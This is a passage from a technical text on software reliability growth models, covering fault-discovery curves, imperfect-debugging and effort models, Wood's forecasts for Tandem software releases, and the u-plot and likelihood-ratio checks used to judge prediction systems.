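This is small when λ is large, because testers have almost certainly found the fault, and small when λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies in between. Differentiating with respect to λ gives e^(−λt)(1 − λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. At that rate the contribution is

1/(et)

and no other rate can give a higher value. If the program began with N faults, their combined contribution is at most

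N/(et)

For N = 100 and t = 10,000 hours, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures per hour, which is one failure every 272 hours. The failure rate would reach this limit only if each of the 100 faults had a rate of exactly one failure per 10,000 hours, and about 37 of them would then be expected to survive the test. A fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours contributes less than a hundredth of the worst-case amount per fault, because it has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving. A fault that causes one every million hours contributes about a fortieth, even though it will almost certainly survive.

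The limit applies to an average over all possible outcomes of testing, so an individual program can exceed it. If all 100 faults had the worst possible rate, the number left after testing would typically vary by about five either way. Nearly half of such programs would fail more than 0.0037 times an hour, but few would fail more than 0.0047 times. Real faults have widely scattered rates, which puts the expected failure rate well below the limit. For log-normal rates, Bishop and Bloomfield's 2003 paper gives a lower limit, N/(σt√(2π)), whenever σ is more than about 1.08. With σ = 3, a typical value for a large system, the limit in the example drops from 0.0037 to 0.0013 failures per hour.

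The method requires a value for N, the number of faults at the start, which the discovery curve can't provide. An engineer can estimate N from the program's length and a typical density of faults, as Musa did. The IEEE publishes typical fault densities for organisations at different levels of process maturity. An estimate of N that is ten times too low makes the limit ten times too low, and an infinite N makes the limit useless. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, point out that the limit is plainly invalid once testers have found more faults than the estimated N, and that the method has no standard way of revising the estimate. Slow diagnosis also raises the limit. If each fault causes d failures on average before someone corrects it, the limit becomes Nd/(et).

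The method is most useful when N is small, for instance when engineers count only the faults that could make a safety system fail dangerously. Bishop and Bloomfield's 2002 paper calculates the chance that a program will run without failing for a further period as long as the test. For a program with one fault, this chance is at least 75 percent. In the worst case, the fault has an even chance of going undetected in the test and, if it does, an even chance of causing a failure in the following period. For five faults, the minimum is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent. If the engineers believe there is only a one in ten chance that the program has any dangerous fault, the minimum is 97.5 percent. That figure depends heavily on their belief, which is hard to justify and which a single dangerous failure would refute.

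The other requirement is that the program's use does not change. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculates how a change in use affects the limit, assuming that faults are equally likely in every line and that a fault's failure rate is proportional to how often its line runs. In his example, a program runs a common section and then one of two branches, and all three parts are the same length. During testing, 99 percent of runs take the first branch and 1 percent take the second. If users then split evenly between the branches, the second runs 50 times as often as it did in testing, and the limit for the whole program rises about 17-fold. If the testers had split their runs evenly, the limit would have stayed the same even if users then took one branch 99 percent of the time.

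Bishop also compares the original limit with field data from a commercial teleswitch, a remotely controlled switch, with N set 50 percent higher than the number of faults found. The teleswitch's reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of accumulated use. Bishop suggests that the device may have moved from field trials into full service at that point, in which case a limit based on the earlier use would no longer have applied.

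## What happens when repairs add faults or testing is uneven

The teleswitch may have broken only one of the models' assumptions, that people keep using a program in the same way. Most projects break several, because programmers introduce new faults while repairing old ones, developers add code during testing, and testers work harder in some weeks than in others. An analyst can often predict whether each of these will raise or lower the estimates.

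### Repairs that add faults

Suppose a program starts with N faults and each repair adds r new ones on average. Repairing the original faults adds rN, repairing those adds r²N, and so on. If r is less than 1, the eventual total is

N + rN + r²N + … = N/(1 − r)

Suppose each repair adds an average of r new faults. With 100 original faults and r = 0.2, testers will eventually find 125 in total. If r reaches 1, programmers add faults as fast as they remove them.

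When the new faults are as easy to find as the old ones, the expected discovery curve keeps Goel and Okumoto's shape, with a = N/(1 − r) and b = φ(1 − r). The fitted total is then a fair forecast of how many faults will be found, but the residual estimate overstates how many are in the program now. At r = 0.2, an estimate of 25 residual faults means 20 are present and repairing them will create five more. An engineer who instead estimates N from the program's length will underestimate the number of finds, expecting 100 and getting 125.

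Imperfect-debugging models include r, or something like it, as an extra parameter. *Software Dependability Assessment Methods* (Prater, Hitt and Eldredge, 1986) lists one among the models suitable for real-time software such as flight controls. But r is hard to estimate from discovery times, because a program with 125 faults and perfect repair can have the same expected curve as one with 100 faults and r = 0.2, or one with 75 faults and r = 0.4.

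Faults that come from repairs may also be harder to find. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, reports that testers at the computer maker Tandem did not usually test repaired code as thoroughly as the original. Repeated debugging experiments for NASA suggest how rare the leftover faults can be. Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, continued work begun by Nagel and Skrivan (1982). They ran each program on random inputs, corrected faults as they appeared and went back to the original version for the next run.

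In one program for satellite calculations, a fault in the computed longitude caused a failure on about one input in six. The programmer had to refine the repair three times, to fix failures that occurred on roughly one input in 500, one in 4,400 and one in 33,000. The programmer was under personal stress at the time, but a colleague's version of the same program also needed three refinements of earlier repairs. Leftover faults this rare hardly affect the discovery curve, so an estimate of residual faults will tend to miss them.

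Repair records can also overstate the number of faults. In a later NASA experiment, Dunham and Lauterbach (*An Experiment in Software Reliability*, 1988) found that three of the 20 faults recorded for one program had never existed. The programmer had "repaired" code that was already correct.

### New code and a steady inflow of faults

Wood reports that developers often added code throughout the test period, for new features as well as repairs. New code brings new faults, so the rate of fault discovery falls more slowly than it otherwise would, and the fitted estimate of total faults is too high.

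Suppose a program has 80 faults, and testers find each one at a rate of 0.01 per hour. After 100 hours they have found about 51. Developers then add code containing another 40 faults. After 200 hours the testers should have found about 94 of the 120, leaving 26. A single Goel-Okumoto curve fitted to the whole record estimates that 91 faults remain. Its estimate of the failure intensity is much closer, at 0.32 per hour compared with a true value of 0.26.

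A multi-stage model corrects for this by estimating when testers would have found each fault if all the code had been there from the start. With 120 faults present, finding the first 51 would have taken about 55 hours instead of 100. The analyst therefore compresses the first 100 hours into 55, moves every later discovery 45 hours earlier and fits one curve to the adjusted record. In practice, she doesn't know the fault totals of 80 and 120, so she has to estimate them by fitting a separate curve to each stage, using only part of the data each time.

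Change-point models keep the number of faults the same but let the rate of finding them change at some moment s, for instance when a second team joins. After that moment the expected number of finds is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−b₁s − b₂(t − s)))

Suppose a program starts with 100 faults, and testing finds about 1% of the remaining faults per day for the first 100 days and 2% per day after that. About five faults will remain after 200 days. A single curve fitted to all 200 days of data would estimate about 21, because it assumes that the rate never changed.

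Some software never stops changing. Suppose developers add β faults per week and testers find each fault at the rate φ. The fault population grows by β a week and shrinks by φ times its size, so it settles at β/φ, where the two balance. From then on, testers find β faults every week. With β = 2 and φ = 0.05, the population settles at 40. The table shows the expected values for such a program, starting from 100 faults, alongside those from a Goel-Okumoto curve fitted to the record so far.

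| Weeks of testing | Faults present | Fitted residual faults | Finds per week | Fitted finds per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62 | 126 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 45 | 123 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 40 | 192 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The fitted number of residual faults is nearly five times too high because the curve counts faults that nobody has written yet as already present. More data increases the error. A model with β as an extra parameter would fit properly, but there is no final total for it to estimate. There may also be no final total for software that is updated every week or a language model that is repeatedly retrained.

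### Faults that depend on one another

One fault can hide others. Wood gives the example of an application that testers can't run until someone fixes defects in the operating system. Test hours accumulate, but testers find few of the application's own faults.

Ohba (1984), in *Inflection S-Shaped Software Reliability Growth Model*, built a model on this kind of dependence. Suppose testers can reach only a share p of the faults at the start, and that each find makes more of the others reachable. Finds then arrive at the rate

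m′(t) = b(p + (1 − p)m(t)/a)(a − m(t))

and the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))/(1 + ce^(−bt)), where c = (1 − p)/p

When p is 1, this curve is the same as Goel and Okumoto's. When p is less than one half, the rate at which testers find faults rises before it falls. With 100 faults, p = 0.2 and b = 0.1 per week, testers find two faults a week at the start and just over three a week at the peak, in week 14. A Goel-Okumoto curve fitted to those 14 weeks would give an infinite estimate of the total number of faults.

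However, an S-shaped curve is weak evidence of dependence, because a team that grows during testing will also produce one. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) note in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* that such curves generally appear when the horizontal axis is calendar time.

Dunham and Lauterbach measured dependence between faults directly. In programs that three programmers had written independently for a radar-tracking problem, they noticed that some failures disappeared when they repaired either of two apparently unrelated faults. They tested one such pair by running about 1.72 million random inputs through a version with only the first fault, a version with only the second and a version with both. The first fault alone caused 1,607 failures and the second alone caused 1,502. Together they caused 5,021, of which 4,990 were on inputs that did not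 fail with either fault alone. Another 1,122 inputs failed with either fault alone but gave the right answer with both, because the errors cancelled out.

Repairing the second fault would cut the failures from 5,021 to 1,607. But the program had previously handled 1,595 of those 1,607 inputs correctly, so a tester could no longer rely on the earlier passes. If two faults mostly cancel each other out, a correct repair of one makes the program fail more often, and a model in which every repair helps will overestimate reliability. Dunham and Pierce (1986), in *An experiment in software reliability*, suggest that this may be one reason some software gets less reliable with time. These experiments did not establish how common such interactions are.

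Nagel and colleagues looked for dependence between waiting times. They expected runs that took a long time to reach one failure to have a slightly shorter wait for the next. Most of the correlations were positive instead, including one of 0.59 across 49 runs of one program, and they had no firm explanation. Positive correlation makes the length of testing vary more than it would with independent waiting times, so limits calculated by assuming independence tend to be too narrow.

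The order of repair also matters. Hoppa (1995), in *Software Reliability Issues*, tested many partly repaired versions of one program and used the results as data for four models, including the Jelinski-Moranda and Musa models. Choosing the order in which faults were removed could make the predictions more accurate and reduce anomalies that she attributed to interactions, but on a real project that order depends largely on chance.

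Failures also cluster in code that its developers tested too little. Wood found it reasonable to assume that failures are independent, except where a product was behind schedule and its programmers had skimped on their own tests. If testers reach such code late, the sudden rise in failures increases the estimated total number of flaws, but the estimate will be too low if they never reach it.

### Uneven effort

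Changes in testing effort can distort the estimated total number of flaws, making it too high when the team grows and too low when it shrinks. Rerunning old tests to check repairs also makes the estimate too low, because it adds testing hours but seldom reveals new flaws.

A *testing-effort function* replaces time in the model with W(t), the effort spent by time t:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bW(t)))

Shigeru Yamada and his co-workers proposed two versions in 1986. In one, effort is heaviest at the start and tails off. In the other it builds up and then dies away, following

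W(t) = E(1 − e^(−kt²/2))

where E is the total effort that the project will ever spend and k sets the pace. Because E is finite, finds stop at a(1 − e^(−bE)) even though faults remain. If a is 100 and bE is 1, the curve flattens at 63, with 37 faults still in the program. A Goel-Okumoto curve fitted to calendar dates would put the total close to 63.

A project that has recorded its testing hours can plot flaws found against those hours. It needs an effort function only to forecast future hours, and the function adds at least two parameters to estimate.

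### Tests that differ from real use

When testers concentrate on inputs that cause trouble, as Hewlett-Packard's engineers did, they measure a higher failure rate than users will experience. If they neglect something that users do often, the measured rate is too low, and any estimate of the total number of faults will leave out those in the neglected part. Chen, Mathur and Rego found in *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates* that the choice of testing method changed the estimates from Musa's basic model.

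Nagel and colleagues repeated their debugging runs on two programs after changing the mix of inputs to include more locations near the equator. One fault that had caused a failure about once in 97 executions caused none in more than 6,000. Another caused failures five times as often as before. The overall failure rate generally changed less, because increases for some faults offset decreases for others.

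For systems that must respond to rare events, such as nuclear reactor shutdown equipment, engineers often simulate many emergencies and accept the software only if it passes every test. After N passes, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure probability q is the solution to (1 − q)^N = 0.05, which is about 3/N. So 3,000 passes support a limit of 0.001 per emergency, provided that the tests include the different kinds of emergency in the same proportions as in real use.

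Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, extended this to a different mix. Divide the emergencies into classes, and let nᵢ be the number of tests in class i and pᵢ its share of real emergencies. In the worst case, all the failures lie in the class with the fewest tests relative to its use, and the limit becomes approximately

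3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

In one example, one of five classes received only 6 of the 3,000 tests, because engineers expected it to make up 0.2 percent of emergencies. If its true share is 10.2 percent, the formula gives a limit of 0.051, and an exact calculation gives 0.040, about 40 times the original limit of 0.001. Another 300 tests of that class, all passed, would lower the limit to 0.0022. Adding 300 tests to every class would keep it at 0.001 for any shift of up to ten percentage points. The method requires that no test fail, so engineers who find a failure must correct the software and start the tests again.

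### Noise, bias and extra parameters

Wood defends the simple models by arguing that noise probably hides the effects of small violations of their assumptions, while large violations force the analyst to revise the model. Some violations also offset each other, since adding new code makes a discovery curve straighter and rerunning tests makes it bend more. With only 100 finds, chance alone can double the estimated total, so repairs that raise it by a quarter hardly matter. As finds accumulate, the noise shrinks, but the bias from violated assumptions may not. In the inflow example, the error in the fitted number of residual faults grew as testing went on.

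Modellers have usually responded by adding parameters. *A Testing-Effort Based SRGM Incorporating Imperfect Debugging and Change Point* (Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar, 2023) combines three of the corrections described here in one model. A model that contains Goel and Okumoto's as a special case can always fit a past record at least as well, because the analyst can set the extra parameters to values at which they have no effect. A closer fit is therefore not evidence that the model predicts better. At Tandem, the plain Goel-Okumoto curve predicted better than both of Yamada's effort models, and giving rerun hours half weight brought no improvement.

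An extra parameter is more useful when its value comes from a record separate from the failure times. Wood's two-stage model worked reasonably well at Tandem, where he knew when the new code had arrived. A log of test hours can supply the testing effort, and notes on which faults came from earlier repairs can supply r. Chen and colleagues concluded that reliability models need testing data besides failure times.

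## Four Tandem software releases worked through with numbers

Tandem Computers sold machines to businesses that needed them to run without interruption. Wood's 1996 report covers parts of four Tandem software releases over about four years. It gives each release's weekly test record, the forecasts, and the number of defects found in the first year of use. Published records seldom include that last number. In *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) tested a forecasting method on 60 data sets, three of them Wood's. They complain that problems in public records make it hard to tell how many defects were still undetected when the recording stopped.

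### What Tandem counted

At Tandem, developers handed a finished product to a separate quality assurance group. Wood's records run from that handoff until the group approved the product for shipment. Testers filed a problem report for each failure. Wood excluded the 30 to 40 percent of reports that were duplicates or came from misunderstandings of what the software was meant to do. Testers rarely reported failures in the two mildest of Tandem's four severity classes, so he excluded those too, and his estimates cover only serious defects.

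Sorting the reports took up to two weeks, a problem for a manager who has to decide now whether to ship. Wood tried fitting the curve to all the reports, including duplicates, and multiplying the predicted total by the share of reports that had so far proved to be new defects. For Release 2 this gave 171 defects, compared with 184 from the sorted reports. For Release 3 it gave 88, compared with 84.

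To protect confidential figures, Wood scaled the published defect counts and execution times so that Release 1 had 100 defects and 10,000 hours, using the same two factors for all four releases. The scaling preserves the proportions between estimated totals, but it hides the real defect counts, which readers need to judge how much chance affected the data. A count of 100 real defects would typically vary by about 10 percent, and a count of 400 by about 5 percent.

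### Release 1 and the Goel-Okumoto curve

Wood preferred to fit the Goel-Okumoto curve by *least squares*, choosing the values of a and b that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the cumulative weekly counts. The table shows how his forecast for Release 1 developed.

| Week | Hours of execution | Defects found | Predicted total | Predicted residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,823 | 75 | 98 | 23 |
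| 12 | 7,083 | 86 | 116 | 30 |
| 14 | 7,846 | 93 | 129 | 36 |
| 17 | 8,923 | 99 | 139 | 40 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 100 | 133 | 33 |

The first year of use brought 34 more defects, one more than the final forecast.

Wood does not print b, but it follows from the last row if the curve passes through the final point:

100 = 133 × (1 − e^(−10,000b))

e^(−10,000b) = 33/133 = 0.248

b = −ln(0.248)/10,000 = 0.000139 per hour

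A least-squares fit to all 20 weeks gives a slightly higher b, about 0.000146, and a curve that ends at 102 defects. At the lower b, halving the 33 residual defects would have taken another 5,000 hours, half as long as the whole test. Multiplying that b by 33 gives a failure intensity of 0.0046 per hour, or one new defect every 217 hours.

Testers found two defects in the last four weeks, while the curve predicts about seven. Anyone extending the record by eye would probably have guessed that almost no defects were left, so the fitted curve gave a considerably better estimate. However, Wood says customers tended to find defects in configurations that testers could hardly reproduce, such as a very large system running continuously for months. More of the same tests might have missed many of these defects, in which case the close match between 33 and 34 is partly luck.

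The week-10 forecast of 23 remaining defects was too low. Testers found 25 more by week 20, and another 34 turned up in the first year of use. Extended to 10,000 hours, the week-10 curve would have predicted only about eight defects left for customers to find.

Wood's rule of thumb is that a usable forecast should change by no more than 10 percent from one week to the next. At Tandem, forecasts usually became this stable about 60 percent of the way through the test. Release 1's forecast met the rule every week from week 10 onwards. But until week 17 it never fell, and the small weekly changes added up to a rise of 42 percent.

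### Nine models fitted to one record

Wood fitted nine models to the Release 1 data. Two of them, both extensions of the Goel-Okumoto model, gave exactly the same curve as the original.

| Model | Total predicted at week 10 | Total predicted at week 20 | Residual at week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | 71 | 102 | 2 |
| Yamada, effort builds up and dies away | 77 | 111 | 11 |
| Gompertz (another S-shaped curve) | 96 | 112 | 12 |
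| Goel-Okumoto and its two extensions | 98 | 133 | 33 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 140 | 160 | 60 |
| Yamada, effort heaviest at the start | 152 | 213 | 113 |
| Littlewood | 757 | 462 | 362 |

At week 10, the delayed S-shaped model estimated a total of 71 defects, which was impossible because testers had already found 75. Least squares can produce such an estimate because it only fits the curve close to the points. The model's estimate was still below the actual count at week 14.

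The Musa-Okumoto model has no finite total of defects, so its figure depends on a cut-off. Wood calculated when the Goel-Okumoto curve would have reached 90 percent of its residual defects, then used the number of defects that the Musa-Okumoto curve predicted would be found by that time. He acknowledges that taking the cut-off from another model may explain why the Musa-Okumoto model did relatively well.

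After a year, 134 defects were known, so the three lowest totals were too low. The high totals are harder to reject, because a defect that nobody has met in a year may still be there. Wood has some evidence that few serious defects were found later. His first-year counts include reports that Tandem had not yet analysed, and for some releases he found that the number of these that proved to be duplicates or non-defects roughly equalled the number of defects found after the first year. This supports 134 as an estimate of the defects that anyone would ever report, but it gives little information about defects as rare as the 5,000-year class in Adams's IBM records. Littlewood's model allows for such defects, so its total of 462 could be a poor forecast of customers' reports and still be a correct count of faults.

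The result also depends on the fitting method. Fitting the same Goel-Okumoto curve to the same hours by maximum likelihood gave an estimated total of 122 at week 20, reducing the estimated residual from 33 to 22.

A model that fits the test data more closely can still underestimate the remaining defects. Li and Pham (2017), in *A testing-coverage software reliability model considering fault removal efficiency and error generation*, fitted twelve models to the same 20 weekly counts. Their own seven-parameter model fitted best on three of their four measures. It estimated 110 defects in total, which left about 10 to be found, but the first year of use revealed 34. Ohba's inflection S-shaped curve fitted best on the fourth measure and left about four.

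Li and Pham also tested prediction by fitting each model to the first 18 weeks and forecasting the last two. The squared errors totalled 2.7 for their model and 128 for the Goel-Okumoto curve. But testers found nothing in those two weeks, so the comparison favoured curves that had already flattened. The same flattening made the forecasts of field defects too low.

### Hours, weeks and test cases

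All of Wood's main results use execution time. When he plotted Release 4 against calendar weeks instead, the fitting procedure produced no result until week 15 of 19.

| Week | Defects found | Total predicted from execution time | Total predicted from calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 39 | 48 | 457 |
| 16 | 39 | 48 | 178 |
| 17 | 41 | 50 | 125 |
| 18 | 42 | 51 | 101 |
| 19 | 42 | 52 | 85 |

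The final calendar-time estimate was that 43 defects remained, but nine were found in the first year after release. The gap arose because a calendar plot gives every week the same width, although testing ran for 1,618 hours in week 11 and only six hours in week 18. Defects found per hour were falling, but the number found per week stayed fairly steady, so the curve hardly bent.

Counting test cases failed for a different reason. In Release 3, testers ran many short automated tests early on, which accounted for a large share of the test cases but little machine time. The final estimate from test cases was 132 total defects, compared with 84 from execution time and 81 actually found by the end of the first year.

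Wood reports similar trouble with calendar time on the other releases, but calendar time can be an adequate measure when testing is steady. Release 1 had between 359 and 797 hours of testing each week, and Li and Pham's least-squares fit of the Goel-Okumoto curve to its calendar weeks gave a total of 130, close to Wood's 133.

### From the test record to the first year of use

The next table compares the forecasts at the end of testing with the first year's defects, which include those that customers found and those that Tandem found in its own use of the software. The maximum-likelihood column uses the totals that Wood gives for comparison.

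| Release | Found in testing | Predicted residual, least squares | Predicted residual, maximum likelihood | Found in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 22 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 68 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 20 | 9 |

Three of the least-squares forecasts came within three defects of the outcome, but the one for Release 2 was eight times too high. Nothing in the Release 2 record indicated this error. Its predicted total stayed between 178 and 184 from week 12 to the end of testing, the steadiest of the four releases. The predicted total for Release 3, one of the three accurate cases, fell from 163 in week 8 to 84 in week 12 and was still falling when testing stopped.

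Wood explains that Release 2 was a preliminary release that very few customers ran, so its defects had little chance to cause failures. Release 3 was much the same software with some added functions and better performance, and its testing began before testing of Release 2 had finished. Tandem counted each defect against the release in which it was found, and the first-year figures exclude defects that its own staff found during the next major round of testing. Some of the 56 missing defects may therefore be among the 61 that testers found in Release 3. If so, the estimate of the fault population could have been roughly right even though the forecast of field defects was badly wrong.

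Wood then treated the two releases as one long test, with new code added after about 9,700 hours, and applied the two-stage correction for added code. The combined record contained 181 defects and the refitted curve levelled off at 214, which gave an estimate of 33 undiscovered defects. The two releases together had 28 defects in their first year.

Release 4 needed a different adjustment. Groups working on other products were reporting many of its defects, so Wood added their test hours to those of the group responsible for the release.

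Wood anticipates the objection that he tailored the method to the results. He answers that the differences between releases were evident during testing, and that he made the changes while building the models, not in hindsight. This is plausible for Release 4, since anyone could see at the time who was filing the reports. It is less convincing for Release 2, which Wood says his team examined in detail because the model had greatly overestimated its residual defects. The overlap in testing was known beforehand, but the failed forecast seems to have prompted the refit.

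The choice of fitting method raises a similar difficulty. Wood preferred his version of least squares partly because its estimates agreed slightly better with the field data, and the same data were then used as evidence that the method works. If he had settled in advance on maximum likelihood, the more usual choice, the forecast for Release 1 would have been a third too low and the forecast for Release 4 more than twice the actual number. A fair test would have fixed the model, the time axis and the fitting method before applying them to new releases. With Releases 2 and 3 merged, there are only three outcomes to judge by, and Wood concedes that no single method handled all the releases.

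### Limits too wide to guide a decision

Wood counts a forecast as reasonably accurate if the observed number falls within its 90 percent confidence limits. This test can be easy to pass. For Release 4, the maximum likelihood limits for the total were 51 and 106. Since 42 defects had already been found, the predicted number remaining was between 9 and 64. The observed number was nine, at the bottom of this range. A manager might well ship a product with nine serious defects but hold back one with 64.

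The other ways of calculating limits gave ranges that were narrower or included impossible values. Limits based on Wood's preferred least-squares fit ran from 48 to 56 at the end, but those from weeks 12 to 14 had all excluded the final estimate of 52. A second calculation for the same fit, based on the Poisson distribution, gave a lower limit of 40, fewer than the defects already found. In week 18, a more traditional version of least squares gave an estimate of 325 defects, with limits of −3,196 and 3,846. Wood found none of the methods satisfactory but thought the wide maximum-likelihood limits were the most credible.

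Early in a test, even trivial choices about how to enter the data could change the estimate of total defects. Wood had only weekly totals, so he tried scattering Release 4's defects at random within each week. This raised the estimate at week 10 from 84 to 149, but changed it by no more than two from week 13 onwards. In week 7 of Release 3, the estimate was 5,000 with test time in hours and 400 with test time as a percentage of the planned hours. Changing the units should not affect the best fit, but the curve of cumulative defects had levelled off so little that the fitting software stopped at very different estimates.

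Wood did not try to predict how often customers' systems would fail because he thought it too hard to convert hours of testing into hours of customer use. Instead, he treated the predicted number of remaining defects as an upper limit on the number of different failures customers could encounter. In a 1997 follow-up paper, he wrote that Tandem still used the models because they were easy to apply and their results seemed reasonable. But he was concerned that they might be inaccurate, and he called for research to measure how much the violated assumptions mattered.

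## Checking and recalibrating a model's predictions

Wood had to wait a year after each release to check his forecast, and he ended up with three results. An analyst who forecasts the time until the next failure can check the forecast as soon as the program fails again, so a single record of 136 failures can provide a hundred tests. Bev Littlewood and his colleagues at City University in London based their checking methods on forecasts of this kind.

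### Why a good fit is a poor test

A model tends to look more accurate when it is tested on the same data it was fitted to. Brocklehurst (1995) measured this effect in *Software Reliability Prediction*. She generated 100 artificial failure records from each of five models, then fitted to each record the four models that had not produced it, so the fitted model was always the wrong one. When she compared the fitted models with gaps between failures that she had used in the fitting, only 5 percent showed a significant error, about what correct models would show by chance. When she had the models forecast each gap from the earlier gaps alone, 43 percent showed a significant error.

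A fitted curve passes through the middle of the data, so errors in one part of the record offset errors in another. But forecasts start from the end of the curve, where the errors may all go the same way. In one of Brocklehurst's examples, a Jelinski-Moranda curve on average underestimated the past times between failures and overestimated the next one.

In February 2025, Derek Jones complained on a mailing list that researchers kept fitting probability distributions to historical data and seemed reluctant to compare their forecasts with what happened next. Littlewood (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, replied that he had published methods for making that comparison about forty years earlier.

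Those methods judge the model together with how the analyst estimates its parameters and how she turns the estimates into probabilities, for instance by inserting the single best estimate or by averaging over many plausible ones. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, calls this combination a *prediction system*. A realistic model can forecast badly if the estimation is poor, as Littlewood and Sofer found when maximum likelihood estimates repeatedly implied that a faulty program was perfect. Abdel-Ghaly scored the finished forecasts because he saw no practical way to test the parts separately. The models are too complicated for the standard tests of fit, and the usual theory of maximum likelihood does not hold when the number of faults is finite.

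### The u-plot

Before the i-th gap begins, the prediction system supplies a distribution Fᵢ(t), the probability that the gap will last no longer than t. When the failure comes, the analyst puts the observed gap tᵢ into that distribution:

uᵢ = Fᵢ(tᵢ)

If the system predicted an exponentially distributed gap with a mean of 10 hours and the program failed after 2 hours, then u, the predicted probability of a failure that early, is 1 − e^(−2/10), or 0.18. If every predicted distribution were correct, the u values would be independent and spread uniformly between 0 and 1, even though the true distribution changes from one gap to the next. A tenth of them would fall below 0.1 and half below 0.5.

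Here are five invented gaps and the forecasts of two invented systems, both of which predict exponential gaps.

| Observed gap (hours) | Mean predicted by A | u for A | Mean predicted by B | u for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.10 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 16 | 0.53 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.70 |

Five evenly spread values would be 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83. A's values, in order of size, are 0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.39 and 0.53, which are all too small. Failures kept coming sooner than A predicted, so A is too optimistic. B's values run from 0.33 to 0.95 and are all too large, so B is too pessimistic.

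The *u-plot* is a staircase drawn from the sorted values, rising by 1/(n + 1) at each of the n values. For a perfect system, it stays close to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The staircase lies above the diagonal if the system is optimistic and below it if the system is pessimistic. Some systems produce an S shape because they are optimistic about short gaps and pessimistic about long ones.

The largest vertical distance between the staircase and the diagonal is the *Kolmogorov distance*. It is about 0.3 for A and 0.38 for B. With only five forecasts, a perfect system would produce distances like these fairly often, so they don't show that either A or B is imperfect. With 100 forecasts, a perfect system's distance would exceed about 0.14 only one time in 20.

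Sorting the values discards their order, which can hide errors that change over time. Suppose a system predicts waits half as long as they should be for the first half of a record, and twice as long as they should be for the second half. The two errors nearly cancel in the u-plot, leaving an expected distance of less than 0.07. The *y-plot* keeps the order. It converts each u into

x = −ln(1 − u)

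which, for an exponential forecast, is just the observed gap divided by the predicted mean. The analyst then plots the running total of the x values as a fraction of their final sum. The total should climb evenly, reaching half its final value halfway through the forecasts. In this example it reaches 80 percent by then, a distance of 0.3.

### Comparing two systems by likelihood

A prediction system can pass both checks and still be useless. To show this, Miller proposed predicting each gap between failures from an exponential distribution whose mean is the average of the previous two gaps. Abdel-Ghaly tried this on the failures of a program Musa called System 1. The u-plot distance was 0.078 and the y-plot distance was 0.069. Neither was significant, and both were smaller than the distances for the Jelinski-Moranda and Littlewood-Verrall models. The predictions were right on average but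 varied widely from one failure to the next.

The *prequential likelihood ratio* detects such noise as well as bias. The statistician Philip Dawid developed the theory behind it. Each forecast has a probability density f(t), which is high near the gap lengths that the system considers likely. After each failure, the analyst divides the density that system B gave to the observed gap by the density that system A gave to it, and multiplies the results together:

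PLR = ∏ fᴮⱼ(tⱼ) / fᴬⱼ(tⱼ)

B is forecasting better if the ratio keeps growing, and A is if it shrinks towards zero. For the two invented systems, the ratio was 2.2, 2.0, 5.8, 2.4 and 4.0 after each failure in turn. It tends to grow because B's errors are smaller than A's, but the single 12-hour gap, three times as long as B expected, more than halved it. The ratio doesn't show whether either system predicts well, which is why Littlewood calls the u-plot a kind of absolute check and the likelihood a means of choosing between competitors.

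After 135 failures on System 1, the ratio was more than a million to one in favour of the Jelinski-Moranda model over Miller's predictor, and hundreds of billions to one in favour of the Littlewood-Verrall model over the same predictor.

The ratio for those two models was less steady. After 95 failures it favoured Jelinski-Moranda by 6.5 to 1, but after 115 it favoured Littlewood-Verrall by 560 to 1, and after 135 by more than 800 to 1. It changed because Jelinski-Moranda's predictions became much too optimistic. Up to about the 90th failure, 24 of the model's 55 u values were above 0.5, close to the expected half, but only 10 of the 46 after that were.

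### Different winners on different records

Abdel-Ghaly compared ten prediction systems on System 1, starting with the 36th failure. The table gives results for five of them, and its last column shows how strongly the likelihood ratio favoured Littlewood's 1981 model over each of the others by the end of the record.

| Model | u-plot distance | Bias | Ratio in favour of Littlewood's model |
|---|---|---|---|
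| Jelinski-Moranda | 0.190 | too optimistic | 7,000 to 1 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 0.153 | too optimistic | 1,300 to 1 |
| Power law | 0.159 | too pessimistic | 50 to 1 |
| Littlewood-Verrall | 0.144 | too pessimistic | 33 to 1 |
| Littlewood | 0.081 | none detected | |

The two models that treat all faults as equally easy to find did worst. On a second record, which had 86 failures, however, the Jelinski-Moranda model showed no significant bias, and its likelihood was within a factor of three of the best. The Goel-Okumoto model came last by a wide margin, with a distance of 0.271, and this time it was too pessimistic.

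A manager who had picked her model from the results on System 1 would not have known this in advance. Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, therefore stopped looking for a model that was best in general. They advised users to run several models on their own program's failures and trust the one that has predicted those failures well. This assumes that a model's past accuracy will continue, and the reversal between the 95th and 115th failures of System 1 is a reason for caution.

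### Recalibration

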